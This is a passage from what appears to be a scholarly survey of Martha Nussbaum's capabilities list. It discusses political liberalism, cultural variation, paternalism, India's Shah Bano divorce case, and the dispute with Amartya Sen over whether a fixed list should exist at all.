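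Others think capabilities could enter political liberalism another way, through a revision of Rawls's list of primary goods, as Sen had suggested. Brooks (2021), in *Are Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?*, agrees with Sen about where capabilities belong, but argues that only Nussbaum's version can answer Rawls's objections to Sen's proposal.

### Equal weight for every doctrine

The legal philosopher Iris van Domselaar (2009) found an ambiguity in how Nussbaum connects the list with public debate. The list is supposed to be objectively right, as the result of careful moral reflection. Citizens must then decide what each item requires, such as how much health care is enough, without favouring any doctrine. If they disagree about whether a policy is compatible with human dignity, a majority vote would only show what most people think, while applying a philosophical standard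 would mean the procedure was no longer neutral. Van Domselaar concluded that Nussbaum needs an account of how people can know moral truths, which political liberalism discourages her from giving.

*Public Reason and the Central Human Capabilities* (2025) proposes a repair. It lets people bring any moral principle into the debate, however controversial, under two rules:

1. Anyone who adds a principle of a certain weight must let the advocates of every other doctrine add one of equal weight.
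2. If two principles contradict each other, their advocates must persuade one another to revise them, without force or deceit, or else remove both.

A principle's weight depends on its place in its own doctrine, and the weightiest are fundamental principles, which need no other principle to justify them. For a utilitarian, the principle of greatest happiness is fundamental, and a rule about keeping promises is derived from it. People can recognise this without being utilitarians, so the paper argues that they can compare weights without judging which doctrine is true. Anyone who accepts the rules counts as reasonable, because she treats her opponents as equals in the search for moral truth.

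The paper uses adequate nourishment as a test case. A Kantian holds that people must respect the capacity for autonomous action. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, may include practical reason among the results worth having. Both can agree that everyone should have access to enough food to exercise practical reason. But they agree so easily because the paper's consequentialist already values what the Kantian values. The resulting standard may also be too low, since people can reason on a diet that damages their health.

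On abortion, the paper considers a woman whose contraception has failed and whose health is not in danger. It weighs the life of the fetus against her autonomy and suggests that adoption might preserve both, as long as it doesn't disrupt her plans. This overlooks the pregnancy. Nussbaum's list includes reproductive choice, and a woman who must carry a child to term has lost that choice even if someone else raises the child.

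The non-discrimination clause is a harder test. Suppose a religious conservative proposes that the law follow God's commands about sex and marriage, and the Kantian proposes that it treat people equally whatever their sexual orientation. The two principles can be equally important within their own doctrines. They conflict, and neither side persuades the other, so the agreement can include neither principle, and one participant's opposition is enough to remove the clause. If people may debate the list's details but not the list itself, the clause survives, but the procedure has favoured the Kantian from the start.

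According to the paper, participants would avoid such deadlocks by trading. One would give way on the principle that matters most to the other, in return for a similar concession later. This is a sensible way to settle a budget, but applied to the list, it would let other people exchange a gay citizen's equal standing for a concession on another subject. Nussbaum does not allow a government to trade away any of the ten capabilities.

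There is also no common scale for comparing weights across doctrines. If two principles are both fundamental, this shows only that each has the same position in its own doctrine. The paper acknowledges that people might pretend to hold a doctrine that gives less weight to a favourite principle, so that they could get more of their principles accepted. It does not treat this as a problem, because everyone would know that everyone else could do the same.

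The paper also concedes that its method excludes particularists, who judge each case separately rather than from principles. It may exclude many religious people too. A believer who learns how to live from stories, rituals and the example of holy men and women may be unable to say which of her principles are fundamental. The method requires some knowledge of moral theory, so it suits Kantians and utilitarians better than followers of the world's religions, whose support Nussbaum most needs.

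### Actual and hoped-for agreement

Nussbaum does not claim that the world already agrees on her list. In 2007 she wrote that people with many different doctrines could endorse it, and added, "Or so I hope." Rawls likewise said he made "no attempt to prove" that a consensus would form. Barclay objected that such hope is not evidence, because everyone who proposes a political theory hopes that people will come to support it. She also gave little weight to Nussbaum's revision of the list after discussions with feminist activists in India, since they could hardly speak for everyone else.

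Nussbaum points to an existing agreement, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, whose framers came from different nations and religions. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, whom she regards as a founder of political liberalism, called their agreement practical because they endorsed the same rights but disagreed about the theory behind them. Nussbaum says they agreed out of conviction as well as necessity.

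The Declaration shows that such agreement is possible on a long list of demanding items. But only governments and their delegates agreed to it, at a time when much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule. No state voted against it, but eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia, whose delegate objected to the right to change one's religion. The Declaration forbids discrimination by sex but does not mention sexual orientation, so it does not support the most disputed part of Nussbaum's clause.

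The history of the Catholic Church is better evidence for her hope. In 1864 Pope Pius IX condemned the claim that everyone is free to adopt whichever religion he thinks true. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that every person has a right to religious freedom, based on human dignity. The Council gave Catholic reasons for the change, so Catholics could accept it without giving up their faith. Few people in 1864 could have predicted it.

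## How much local variation does the list allow?

People of different faiths would be less likely to support the list if every country had to apply it in the same way. Nussbaum wrote in 2003 that she had kept pluralism in mind from the beginning, and she named six features of her account that leave room for cultural difference:

1. The list is open to revision.
2. Its items are abstract, so each country's citizens, legislators and judges can work out the details.
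3. The public argument for it is free-standing, so nobody has to accept a particular religion or metaphysical theory.
4. The political goal is capability, so people may decline the functioning.
5. Freedom of speech, association and conscience are on the list, and they protect people who live differently from the majority.
6. A good argument for the list does not give one country permission to impose it on another.

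The protected liberties also limit how much governments can differ. A government can't cite national culture as a reason to ban a minority's worship, and Nussbaum thinks anyone who would let it do so is half-hearted about pluralism. By restricting governments in this way, freedom of conscience allows more variety among citizens. Nussbaum is very sceptical about adding rights for cultural groups to the list, because every group contains a hierarchy.

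### Abstract items and national thresholds

Multiple realizability means that different societies can specify a general item on the list and put it into practice in different ways. Kao, in *Feminism Embraces the Sewing Machine*, quotes Nussbaum's view that literacy is a "concrete specification for the modern world" of a more general capability. An ancient society could realize the capability of thought without teaching anyone to read, because people can train their memory and imagination through songs and stories. A country today has to teach reading to realize the same capability, because people who cannot read a contract or a ballot paper have to trust those who can.

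Nussbaum's own example is free speech. German law bans Holocaust denial and most public displays of Nazi symbols, while the American Constitution generally protects both. She thinks a free speech right may suit Germany well but be too restrictive for the United States. Germans have good reason to fear that Nazi propaganda could again cost some citizens their equal standing, so both countries can say they are protecting people's ability to take part in politics.

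But any government can cite its history to justify restricting speech. A ruling party might ban criticism of itself because earlier criticism led to a civil war. The words "free speech" are too vague to rule out such a ban, so the limit has to come from other items on the list. The ban would stop citizens from taking an effective part in political choices, whereas Germany's ban on Holocaust denial still lets Germans oppose every policy of every party. Kao worries that a list open to endless cultural revision could lead to the relativism that Nussbaum rejects. Reading the items together makes this less likely, at least where judges are independent enough to do it.

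Each country also sets its own thresholds. In *The Central Capabilities*, a chapter of *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) leaves this mostly to constitutional law and the courts and legislators who interpret it. She wants them to aim high without being utopian. For example, after Kerala's school meals succeeded, the Supreme Court of India made midday meals compulsory in all government schools, which raised the threshold for the whole country.

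Religious freedom, like the vote, has to be equal. Suppose Christians have Sundays off, but employers may fire Jews and Seventh-day Adventists for refusing to work on Saturdays. The minorities have some religious freedom, but Nussbaum thinks it is unjust that they have less than the majority. She suspects schooling must also be equal or nearly so. For housing, she thinks it may be enough that everyone has a decent home.

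Nussbaum does not settle whether rich and poor countries should have the same threshold. If a poor country may set a lower one, people are entitled to less because of where they were born. If the threshold is the same everywhere, rich countries would have to pay part of the cost, and each nation would have less freedom to decide for itself. The free speech example doesn't settle this, because Germany's history gives it a reason to want a different rule, while poverty only gives a country a reason to accept less than it wants. Governments that measure poverty by capabilities already choose their own cut-offs, and may do so for either kind of reason.

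### Where governments may require functioning

Nussbaum argues that capabilities protect religious diversity because people can support a right without using it. Her main example is the Amish, who support the right to vote but will not vote. She adds that a woman who believes women should live in seclusion can support the listed liberties for all women while using few of them herself. The list is also short, which leaves believers free to value many other things.

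Nussbaum's exception for children covers compulsory schooling and, Kao reports, also lets governments require functioning in the areas of children's health, emotional well-being, bodily integrity and dignity.

Nussbaum makes another exception for respectful treatment by the state. She imagines the American government giving every citizen a penny, which they can pay back to be treated with respect, and humiliating anyone who keeps it. Everyone could afford respect, but she finds the arrangement unacceptable because a government has to treat people with respect whether or not they ask for it. She also says virtually everyone who uses the capabilities approach would ban slavery, even if a majority wanted it and the slaves had signed a contract. The same limit on consent applies to religious law. A woman may choose to defer to her husband, but the state may not give her a lower legal status,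 even if she agrees to it.

It is less clear what to do about adults who put their own capabilities at risk. According to Kao, in *Women and Human Development* (2000) Nussbaum allowed governments to ban or regulate dangerous drugs, extremely violent sports and driving without a seat belt. In 2011 she described drugs, risky sports and the sale of organs as matters of reasonable disagreement, and left many such questions to ordinary politics. A country could then satisfy the list whether it banned boxing or allowed it.

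### How an option affects people who refuse it

The Amish example is persuasive because other people's votes hardly affect Amish life. But other options can change a community even for members who never use them.

If the law lets a husband keep his wife at home, he does not need to persuade her to stay. Once the law protects her right to leave, she can bargain with him, and others may ask her to explain why she stays. A woman who values seclusion as a shared duty has lost something, even though nobody has forced her to go out. She may also have fewer women to share that life with if many of her neighbours choose differently.

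Schooling affects a community more directly. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court ruled in favour of Amish parents who refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade, when most are about fourteen, because they feared that high school would draw the children away from the faith. Most Amish children join the church as adults. They may stay because they find the life good or because they have little preparation for any other, and the number who stay does not show which. More schooling would make their choice more clearly their own, but it would also expose them to the influences their parents fear. Nussbaum's approach favours requiring whatever schooling adult choice depends on, though she lists homeschooling among the questions she has not settled.

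Nussbaum says the state should respect people who prefer an authoritarian religion, as long as the state firmly guarantees basic opportunities and "exit options". Leaving usually takes money. The Hutterites, a Christian group in North America, hold their property in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that members expelled for joining another church had no claim to a share of their colony's assets. They were free to leave but had to start again with nothing. If the law gave departing members a share, leaving would be more realistic, but every colony would have to plan for these payments, and those who stayed would no longer hold everything in common in the same sense.

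Nussbaum's later work strengthens the case for such payments. She adopts the argument of the political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit that people need to be able to count on keeping a capability. Nussbaum applies it to Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat who had left an abusive husband. Vasanti first depended on a loan from her brothers, who could have demanded the money back or turned her out of the house. A loan from SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women, made her independent of them. By this standard, a formal right to leave a community does little for a member whose relatives control everything she would need to use it.

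Capabilities protect believers from being forced to act against their faith, but they do not prevent a tradition from changing. Nussbaum can accept this, as Rawls did when he held that a just constitution could not leave every way of life equally easy to maintain. But a religious leader who says the list would weaken the community may then be right, even if the law never forces any member to do anything.

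### Is the approach paternalistic?

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Deneulin (2002), in *Perfectionism, Liberalism and Paternalism in Sen and Nussbaum's Capability Approach*, argued that capability policies inevitably promote one conception of the human good, and asked whether they could still respect each person's freedom to pursue the good as they see it. A government that promotes capabilities has to decide what schools should teach and which opportunities deserve public money, and those decisions require some view of what is worth doing.

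This shows that the approach relies on judgements of value, but these do not always interfere with anyone's choices. If a city builds a park, residents who dislike parks can stay away. They may resent the tax, but the city taxes them to give other people an opportunity, not to improve their own lives. Nussbaum also rejects some paternalistic policies. The philosopher Richard Arneson has defended using government power to make people live healthily, and she replies that governments should promote the ability to be healthy and leave the choice to each person. The charge of paternalism is stronger against bans on what adults do to themselves, such as the seat belt laws she accepted in 2000. She could defend some of these bans by their effects on others, but she also wants to stop people from giving up their own capabilities.

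Carter (2014), in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, found a tension between two aims that capability theorists share. Avoiding paternalism is a reason to emphasise capabilities, while avoiding fetishism (valuing a means as if it were the end) is a reason to emphasise functionings. Nussbaum shows both tendencies, writing that capabilities would be pointless if everyone slept through life and never used them, but also that they are valuable in themselves as areas of freedom. If the ability to play matters because playing is good, a government that protects that ability has favoured one activity over others.

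Carter argued that the capability approach can remove all paternalism only by holding that freedom has a value that does not depend on what people are free to do. Nussbaum had already given reasons to reject this view in 2003. She thought that an employer's freedom to discriminate by race was bad in itself, and that a government that praised freedom in general would insult believers who do not organise their lives around it. Carter answers that any reasons for rejecting the view come from outside the capability approach. Nussbaum's do, since they rest on her ideas about justice and respect. She can therefore keep her list, but she can't claim that it favours no activities.

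Adaptive preferences raise a related problem. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, argues that Nussbaum's account of them still depends on the view of the good life she was supposed to have abandoned. If two women are equally content with seclusion, an official who decides that only one has adapted to deprivation needs a standard for distinguishing them. Nussbaum can avoid much of this difficulty in practice if the government gives both women the same options and lets each decide. The government then doesn't have to judge either woman's state of mind, though it must still decide which options to provide.

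### Shah Bano and the law of divorce

In many countries, the people who would have to provide an option object to it on religious grounds. Nussbaum (2012), in *The Role of Religion*, the online edition of a chapter from *Women and Human Development*, calls the conflict between religious liberty and sex equality a dilemma because liberal democracies regard both as very important. Kao explains that Nussbaum's proposed test starts from each person's capability, so a practice that benefits a religious community as a whole may still be unjust to some of its members. Under this test, the state must not substantially burden religion unless it has a compelling interest and uses the least restrictive means. Nussbaum took this standard from a 1993 American law and added that protecting the central capabilities always counts as a compelling interest.

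The test can favour religion. Nussbaum would let Hindus use marijuana during the spring festival of Holi even where it is illegal for everyone else. But she would uphold India's bans on untouchability and on *sati*, the burning of a widow on her husband's funeral pyre.

The Shah Bano case is harder. Chibber explains in *Charting a New Path Toward Gender Equality in India* that a person's religion determines which law governs marriage, divorce, maintenance and inheritance in India. In 1975 Mohammed Ahmed Khan, a lawyer in Indore, put his wife Shah Bano out of their home after more than forty years of marriage. In 1978 she asked a court to make him support her, and he divorced her. He argued that under Muslim law he owed her only the *mahr*, a sum promised at marriage, and support for the *iddat*, a waiting period of about three months after divorce. She relied on a section of the criminal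 code that required men of every religion to support a former wife who could not support herself. In 1985 the Supreme Court rejected his appeal against an order to pay her about 179 rupees a month, when by her account he earned about 60,000 rupees a year.

Nussbaum's test supports the order. A husband who pays more than the minimum breaks no Muslim duty, so the order burdened his religious practice only slightly. It placed a heavier burden on the scholars and community leaders who claimed authority over Muslim family law. On Nussbaum's principle, their authority counts only as far as it serves individual Muslims, including divorced women. The state had a compelling interest in ensuring that Shah Bano had food and shelter, and in giving her the same protection as women of other religions. Its means were also limited, since the order did not affect the husband's right to divorce or the rules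 about *mahr*.

The ruling led to large protests, although Manushi (2022), an Indian women's magazine, points out that the Supreme Court had upheld maintenance for divorced Muslim women in 1979 and 1980 without an outcry. In the 1979 judgment, Justice Krishna Iyer wrote about social injustice to women and never used the word "Muslim". He also said that courts should take into account whatever a husband had already paid under his community's law. In 1985, Chief Justice Chandrachud interpreted the Qur'an and called for a single civil code for all Indians. Relations between Hindus and Muslims were also worsening at the time, so the wording may not explain the whole difference in reaction. But unlike Chandrachud's interpretation of the Qur'an, Iyer's reasons were ones that citizens of any faith could share, as Nussbaum's free-standing argument requires.

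Kao criticises Nussbaum for a similar mistake in another Indian case, about Christian inheritance rules that favoured sons. Nussbaum argued that a church's ability to enrich itself was not part of the core of Christianity. Kao replies that a government should not decide what belongs to that core, and that Nussbaum could simply have objected that the rules harmed women.

Shah Bano publicly renounced the judgment after religious leaders told her that it was contrary to Islam. If she did so freely, her choice is compatible with Nussbaum's approach, under which a woman can have a right to support without having to collect it. But she would have risked her place in the community by keeping the money, and a court order could not remove that risk. Choudhury, in *(Mis)appropriated Liberty*, describes Muslim women in India as often caught between loyalty to their community and a desire for more freedom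 and equality within it.

In 1986 Parliament passed a law that many people took to end a Muslim husband's duty to support his ex-wife after the *iddat*. A divorced woman who needed help had to turn to her relatives or to a board that managed Muslim charitable property. A couple could choose the general law instead, but only if both agreed, so the woman needed the consent of the man who would have to pay. *The Shah Bano Controversy* reports that women's advocates blamed the lack of a uniform civil code for institutionalising discrimination. If the 1986 law is read as ending the husband's duty, it fails Nussbaum's test even when relatives pay reliably, because Muslim women lost a claim that other women kept.

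In 2001 the Supreme Court upheld the law but reinterpreted it to require that, during the *iddat*, a husband make fair provision for his former wife's whole future. This gave some Muslim women an advantage, since the general law had until then capped support at 500 rupees a month. Nath (2013) argues that after 1985 Indian practice moved from putting either religious autonomy or gender equality first to accommodating both. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that divorced Muslim women may also use the general law.

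India therefore did not need a single family code to protect divorced women's capabilities. Nussbaum's approach permits separate religious codes if each gives women equal standing, although Chibber found male dominance in all of India's codes and favoured replacing them. A uniform code could also fail to protect women if it copied the majority's customs. The table gives other examples. Those on family law and marriage apply Nussbaum's principles, in some cases to practices she did not judge herself.

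| Subject | Compatible with the list | Incompatible with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Banning Holocaust denial, or permitting it | Punishing people for opposing the government |
| Worship | Exempting a religious festival from a drug law | Letting employers fire people for keeping their holy day |
| Seclusion | Leaving a woman free to stay at home | Letting her family keep her there by force |
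| Family law | Separate codes that treat the sexes equally | Giving daughters a smaller inheritance than sons |
| Marriage | Debating whether to allow plural marriage | Allowing several spouses to men but not to women |

### Who may enforce the list?

Indian judges and legislators settled these disputes themselves. Nussbaum wants this to be the normal way of putting the list into practice, even in countries that get it wrong. Outsiders may argue that a country's laws are unjust, but she would allow military and economic sanctions only in very grave cases that involve "traditionally recognized crimes against humanity". A state's sovereignty, grounded in the consent of its people, is an important part of her view.

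Respect for state sovereignty answers the fear that a universal list would give powerful countries an excuse to invade weaker ones. But it protects a government best when the people have consented to that government, and women excluded from politics have had no chance to consent. If sovereignty depends on consent, a state that excludes them has a weaker claim to be left alone. Nussbaum could still oppose sanctions because they often hurt the people they are supposed to help, but that objection depends on consequences and would not hold in every case.

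The Taliban government in Afghanistan is a difficult case for her rule. It barred girls from secondary school after taking power in 2021, and in 2025 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two of its leaders on charges of persecution on grounds of gender. The court treats such persecution as a crime against humanity, but the law the Allies applied at Nuremberg named only political, racial and religious persecution. The court's founding treaty added gender in 1998. If "traditionally" means the older law, Nussbaum's exception does not cover the Taliban's treatment of women, however grave it is. Other countries could then condemn it, offer Afghan girls online lessons and take in women who escape, but they could not impose sanctions to stop it.

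## Should there be a fixed list at all?

Nussbaum lets each nation's citizens work out what the ten capabilities require, but she gives every nation the same ten to start from. Sen thinks citizens should also decide what goes on the list. He and Nussbaum would name many of the same capabilities, but they disagree about whether a philosopher can settle on a list before the public has discussed it.

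### Sen's objection to a final list

Sen has often made lists himself. He and the economist Jean Drèze used short ones to study hunger and to assess India's economic and social record, and he helped choose the few capabilities behind the United Nations' Human Development Index. He also calls Nussbaum's list "extremely useful" for setting out minimal rights against deprivation. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he compared writing a "fixed and final" list to building a mausoleum. He objected only to that kind of list, one that would serve every purpose and never change, even as people came to understand capabilities better.

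A year later, Sen gave three reasons for this view. First, people use capabilities for different purposes. Someone studying a famine needs to know who can get food, while someone comparing the lives of men and women in a rich country may need to know who has any free time. Second, social conditions change. Sen thinks it was reasonable for India, at independence in 1947, to concentrate on elementary education and basic health, and not to worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country and beyond. Now that the internet exists, he regards access to it as a very important capability for all Indians. Third, discussion can reveal the importance of a capability even when conditions stay the same. Feminist economists, for example, drew attention to freedom from fixed family roles, which earlier writers had hardly recognised.

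Sen adds that leaving a capability off a final list means "putting a zero weight on that capability for every exercise". If a committee had written such a list for India in 1947 and omitted long-distance communication, an official studying rural isolation today could not count the lack of an internet connection as a loss in itself. A fixed list also would not settle how much each item counts. Sen would put food before shelter when people are dying of hunger, but he might reverse the order where most people eat well and many have no shelter.

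Nussbaum can accept the internet example without changing her list. She already treats literacy as the modern form of a more general capability, and she could say the same of internet access, which people now use to learn, keep in touch and take part in politics. Freedom from fixed family roles fits under practical reason and affiliation. But the more demands a general item covers, the less it helps a government decide what to do. Somebody still has to notice that it has become unjust for a village to lack the internet, and people often notice such injustices by arguing about them.

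The point about zero weight depends on what the list is for. Nussbaum offers hers as a partial account of justice, so a capability she leaves off may still matter in other ways. She accepts, for instance, that motorcyclists may greatly resent helmet laws, though she doesn't think these laws violate basic justice. But she also wants to use the list to compare the quality of life in different countries, and this comparison would miss anything valuable that a country gives its people but that isn't on the list.

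### Scrutiny across borders

Without a final list, Sen needs another way to decide which capabilities matter everywhere. He asks whether a claim would survive open and informed discussion, and he insists that it include people from other countries. He thinks even a country's domestic arrangements need outside criticism, because people who share a custom may also share a prejudice in its favour. Rawls, by contrast, worked out his principles of justice for a single society, which he imagined as closed to the rest of the world.

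Sen takes this idea from Adam Smith, who argued that we can judge our own feelings and motives only by viewing them "as at a certain distance from us", through the eyes of other people. Smith's remarks on ancient Athens show why this might help. Athenians abandoned unwanted newborn babies, and Smith noted that the custom was so familiar that even Plato and Aristotle accepted it. Sen's modern examples are the stoning of adulterous women in Afghanistan under the Taliban and the death penalty in the United States. An American who takes executions for granted should consider why other countries have abolished them, just as a Taliban judge should consider what critics abroad say about stoning. Sen wants foreigners to contribute reasons that local people may have missed, not to vote on the outcome, and those reasons have to withstand criticism too.

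On this view, a list is universal in justification if it would survive such scrutiny. Nobody can carry out the test fully, because it requires a worldwide discussion in which everyone is informed and nobody is afraid to speak. Jansson (2016) complains in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* that Sen says very little about who should deliberate, where, or on whose initiative. Sen offers partial evidence that public reasoning works across borders. He notes that governments that violate human rights often become defensive when campaigners publicise what they have done. This suggests that they find their conduct hard to justify in public, though some may only fear losing trade or aid.

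### Nussbaum's case for definite content

Nussbaum argued for a list in 2003, before Sen published these reasons, but she already knew of his reluctance to endorse one and thought it undermined his own aims. She pointed out that he writes about health, education and political liberty as if every government had to secure them, and she found it puzzling that he would not say which capabilities justice requires.

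Nussbaum's main target was Sen's *Development as Freedom* (1999), where he often wrote as if capabilities were instances of one general good, freedom. She doubted that a government could promote freedom in general, because freedoms conflict. If rich people are free to give large sums to political campaigns, poor people's votes are worth less. If landowners are free to keep all their land, a government cannot redistribute any of it to the poor. Every freedom also restricts somebody, because a person is free to do something only if others are forbidden to stop her.

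Freedoms also differ in importance, and Nussbaum does not think that people's willingness to pay for a freedom measures how important it is. Some motorcyclists would pay a good deal to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote, and some would want to be paid to use it. She still regards the right to vote as a basic entitlement and the freedom to ride without a helmet as trivial.

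Other freedoms are bad, such as the freedom to harass women at work or to hang out a sign saying "No Blacks here". At a public discussion in Bielefeld, Germany, in July 2001, Sen responded that freedom is always good in itself, though people can use it badly. He compared it to male strength, which is good even though some men use it to beat women. Nussbaum replied that some freedoms include injustice in their definition. A strong man can use his strength to carry furniture, but nobody can exercise the freedom to turn away black customers without wronging them. Sen could describe the sign as a misuse of free speech, which is good in itself. But then whether the freedom is good depends on whether we call it "putting up signs" or "turning away black customers", and we already need a view about which freedoms matter to choose between these descriptions.

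Nussbaum concluded that a theory of justice needs definite content. If a constitution promised all citizens only "freedom understood as capability", nobody could say whether the country was just. Her main example is the care of children, frail old people and many disabled people, which women mostly provide and which Rawls's list of primary goods left out. Replacing his goods with capabilities would not correct this unless someone also put care on the list.

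Nussbaum also considered whether each nation could write its own list. Many traditional ideas of justice made women second-class citizens, so a nation that followed its traditions might leave out what women most need. The United States does not recognise a basic right to health care, and she denied that the country is right simply because it chose this. Sen has always refused to judge people's well-being by their preferences, so Nussbaum thought he would be inconsistent if he accepted whatever a nation preferred.

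These arguments are stronger against praise of freedom in general than against Sen's considered view. In another 2004 essay, he wrote that a freedom can be a human right only if it is important enough and other people can do something to protect it. He argued in 2009 that people can recognise an injustice without a complete theory of justice. Nobody needs a list of ten capabilities to know that a government that lets its people starve is unjust. A list is more useful in less obvious cases, such as a country that feeds and educates everyone but leaves the care of old people to their daughters. People need some account of what a country should achieve to decide whether this one has done enough.

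### How much disagreement remains?

Nussbaum describes her list as open-ended and expects to revise it in response to criticism. Sen accepts that some basic capabilities will "no doubt figure in every list". Part of their dispute is therefore about positions that neither of them holds, since Sen attacks a list that can never change and Nussbaum attacks the promotion of all freedoms alike.

Nussbaum and Sen disagree about who may change the list. Nussbaum revises hers when she finds an argument persuasive. Sen wants public discussion to be able to add or remove items even if the theorist is not persuaded. Suppose a parliament decides, after a free debate, that play is not a matter of justice and removes it from the bill of rights. Nussbaum would respect the parliament's authority but say that the country had become less just. Sen would examine the reasons on both sides, including any from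 abroad, and might conclude that the parliament was right.

They also disagree about what makes a list correct. Nussbaum relies on the strength of the arguments for it, and Sen on whether it would survive open discussion. This would matter in practice only if people kept rejecting a claim, such as women's right to vote, after a fully open and informed discussion. Nussbaum could say those people were mistaken. Sen would have to give up the claim or decide that the discussion had not really been open. If he always decided it had not been open, his test could never count against a claim, because "open" would mean "ending in the right answer". Nussbaum has a similar problem when she counts people as "reasonable" only if they accept equal respect.

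### Criteria, philosophers and citizens

The philosopher and economist Ingrid Robeyns thinks we should distinguish the capability approach from particular theories based on it. In *Capabilitarianism* (2016), she objects that Nussbaum gives the approach only two uses: comparing the quality of life and theorising about justice. Researchers have also used it to define economic efficiency, rethink the purpose of education, design technology and evaluate small development projects. No single list would suit all these uses, but anyone doing a particular study has to choose some capabilities and may choose badly.

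In a 2003 paper on gender inequality, Robeyns proposed five criteria for choosing them:

1. State the list explicitly and defend it.
2. Explain and justify the method that produced it.
3. Suit the level of abstraction to the purpose. A philosopher can be more abstract than someone advising a ministry.
4. For measurement or policy, first write down the ideal list and then shorten it to fit the available data and other practical limits. Readers can then see what was dropped.
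5. Include every important capability, and do not list one separately if it is already part of another.

She used these criteria to draw up a list of fourteen capabilities for studying gender inequality in Western societies. It includes being able to care for others and to decide how to spend one's time, which Nussbaum does not list separately. Otherwise the two lists are quite similar, even though Robeyns doubts that Nussbaum's method is legitimate for measuring the quality of life. This suggests, though only weakly because both writers are Western academics, that the method makes little difference to the content. The criteria make a researcher's bias easier to detect but do not remove it, and two people who followed them carefully could still produce different lists.

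In *Making Capability Lists*, Claassen (2011) defends the philosopher's right to propose a list. He separates political objections, about who has the authority to choose, from epistemological ones, about who knows enough. He answers the political objection by treating the philosopher as a citizen who offers her list to the public and hopes to persuade them, rather than as a king whose conclusions become law. On this view, she bypasses democracy no more than a campaigner with a manifesto does. Claassen considers this more respectful of democracy than Sen's position. But Nussbaum wants her list to guide constitutions, and a court that enforces a constitution can overrule a majority. Even if one generation freely adopts the list, later generations may find it hard to change.

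Claassen suggests that philosophers should draw on public debates and other evidence to meet the epistemological objection. He notes that, ironically, this can bring them more criticism on political grounds. For example, Nussbaum consulted Indian feminists, and Barclay objected that these women did not speak for everyone else. Barclay could not have raised this objection if Nussbaum had presented the list purely as her own argument.

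The development ethicist David Crocker gives citizens a larger role. Crocker (2006), in *Sen and Deliberative Democracy*, emphasises Sen's view that policies should promote people's agency, their ability to act and decide for themselves, and not only good things that happen to them. Suppose an aid organisation builds a clinic in one village on its own initiative, while the people of another village discuss their needs and choose to build one. Both villages may gain the same capability for health, but only the second has exercised its agency. But landlords may dominate such a discussion, and women may be afraid to speak, so Crocker's approach needs rules for a fair discussion.

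The philosopher Morten Fibieger Byskov thinks philosophers can help with this. In *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities* (2017), he called the opposition between philosophy and democracy counterproductive and asked how philosophy could strengthen democratic procedures. He later proposed that a philosopher and the public each produce a list, compare the two and try to agree, repeating this as often as necessary. If they cannot agree, neither has final authority. That may be tolerable in a long constitutional debate, but in an epidemic a government may have to decide within days whether to restrict people's movements to protect their health.

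### Does democracy already need a list?

Anyone who leaves the list to democratic discussion has to say what makes a discussion democratic. People who are starving, or who risk a beating if they speak, cannot take part as equals. Critics of Sen have built a regress argument on this fact:

1. A list of capabilities is legitimate only if a fair discussion has produced it.
2. A discussion is fair only if the participants already have certain capabilities, such as education and freedom of speech.
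3. Someone must therefore select those capabilities before the discussion begins.
4. If another fair discussion selects them, its participants need certain capabilities too, and so on without end. If a theorist selects them, she has written a list without public discussion.

In practice, people can start from an unfair discussion and improve it. Swiss men rejected women's suffrage in a national referendum in 1959 and approved it in another in 1971. But this does not fully answer the argument, because we need a standard of fairness to call the second result an improvement. We cannot get that standard from the referendums themselves, since women could not vote in either one.

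Sen's best response is to accept that public reasoning requires some capabilities and to count these among the ones that belong on every list. He would then have to let theorists select a few capabilities in advance. The table shows roughly how much of Nussbaum's list this would justify.

| Central capability | Needed for a fair discussion | Not needed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily health | Enough food and medical care to take part | Care for people who will never be able to take part |
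| Bodily integrity | Safety from violence and freedom to attend | Opportunities for sexual satisfaction |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Education and free speech | Music and art for their own sake |
| Affiliation | Equal standing with other speakers | Friendships outside politics |
| Other species | Nothing directly | Living with concern for animals and nature |
| Play | Nothing directly | Laughter and recreation |

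Like Gewirth's argument from agency, this argument therefore supports a list, but a shorter one than Nussbaum's. Nussbaum has a further reason to find the shorter list inadequate. She criticised a proposal to repair Rawls's theory by adding care to his primary goods, because it would value care as a way to help people become cooperating citizens again. A woman with advanced dementia will never become one again, and Nussbaum thinks she is owed care for her own sake. A list that included health only because people need it for debate would have the same fault. Sen could reply that the short list only gets the discussion started, and that the participants may then add care for everyone. But this woman could not take part, so she would depend on others to make the case for her.

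Jansson argues that Sen is also less neutral than he appears. Sen treats deliberation as valuable before anyone has deliberated about its value, and he wants citizens to have a vote and a free press and also to examine their own values in conversation with others. Jansson concludes that Sen favours personal autonomy over ways of life based on tradition, authority or religion. Byskov mentions a believer who thinks that questioning her faith would send her to hell as a blasphemer. She could not examine her values as Sen asks. Sen might answer that she only has to discuss claims about justice, not her private faith, but this would help her only if her views about justice did not depend on her faith.

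Carter would avoid the problem by promoting freedom as such, so that neither philosophers nor voters select particular capabilities. Claassen replied in *Selecting a List* (2020) that any capability theory has to treat some capabilities as basic, but that there are many more ways to choose them than Sen's and Nussbaum's. He agreed with Carter that choosing capabilities for the sake of well-being is paternalistic, but not that choosing them for the sake of autonomy is. Nussbaum could not easily use this defence, because she refuses to make autonomy the basis of politics. Sen could use it more easily if Jansson is right that he already values autonomy, but he would then have to tell the believer that he is not neutral about how she should live.

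## Does respect for culture count against a universal list?

Sen and Nussbaum disagree about who should write a list, but both think some capabilities matter in every country. Many people find this belief disrespectful to other cultures. They may be making any of three claims, which have different consequences for the list.

One claim is that values differ between societies. If most people in a country see nothing wrong with giving daughters a smaller inheritance, the list is not universally accepted today, but that does not affect whether it is justified.

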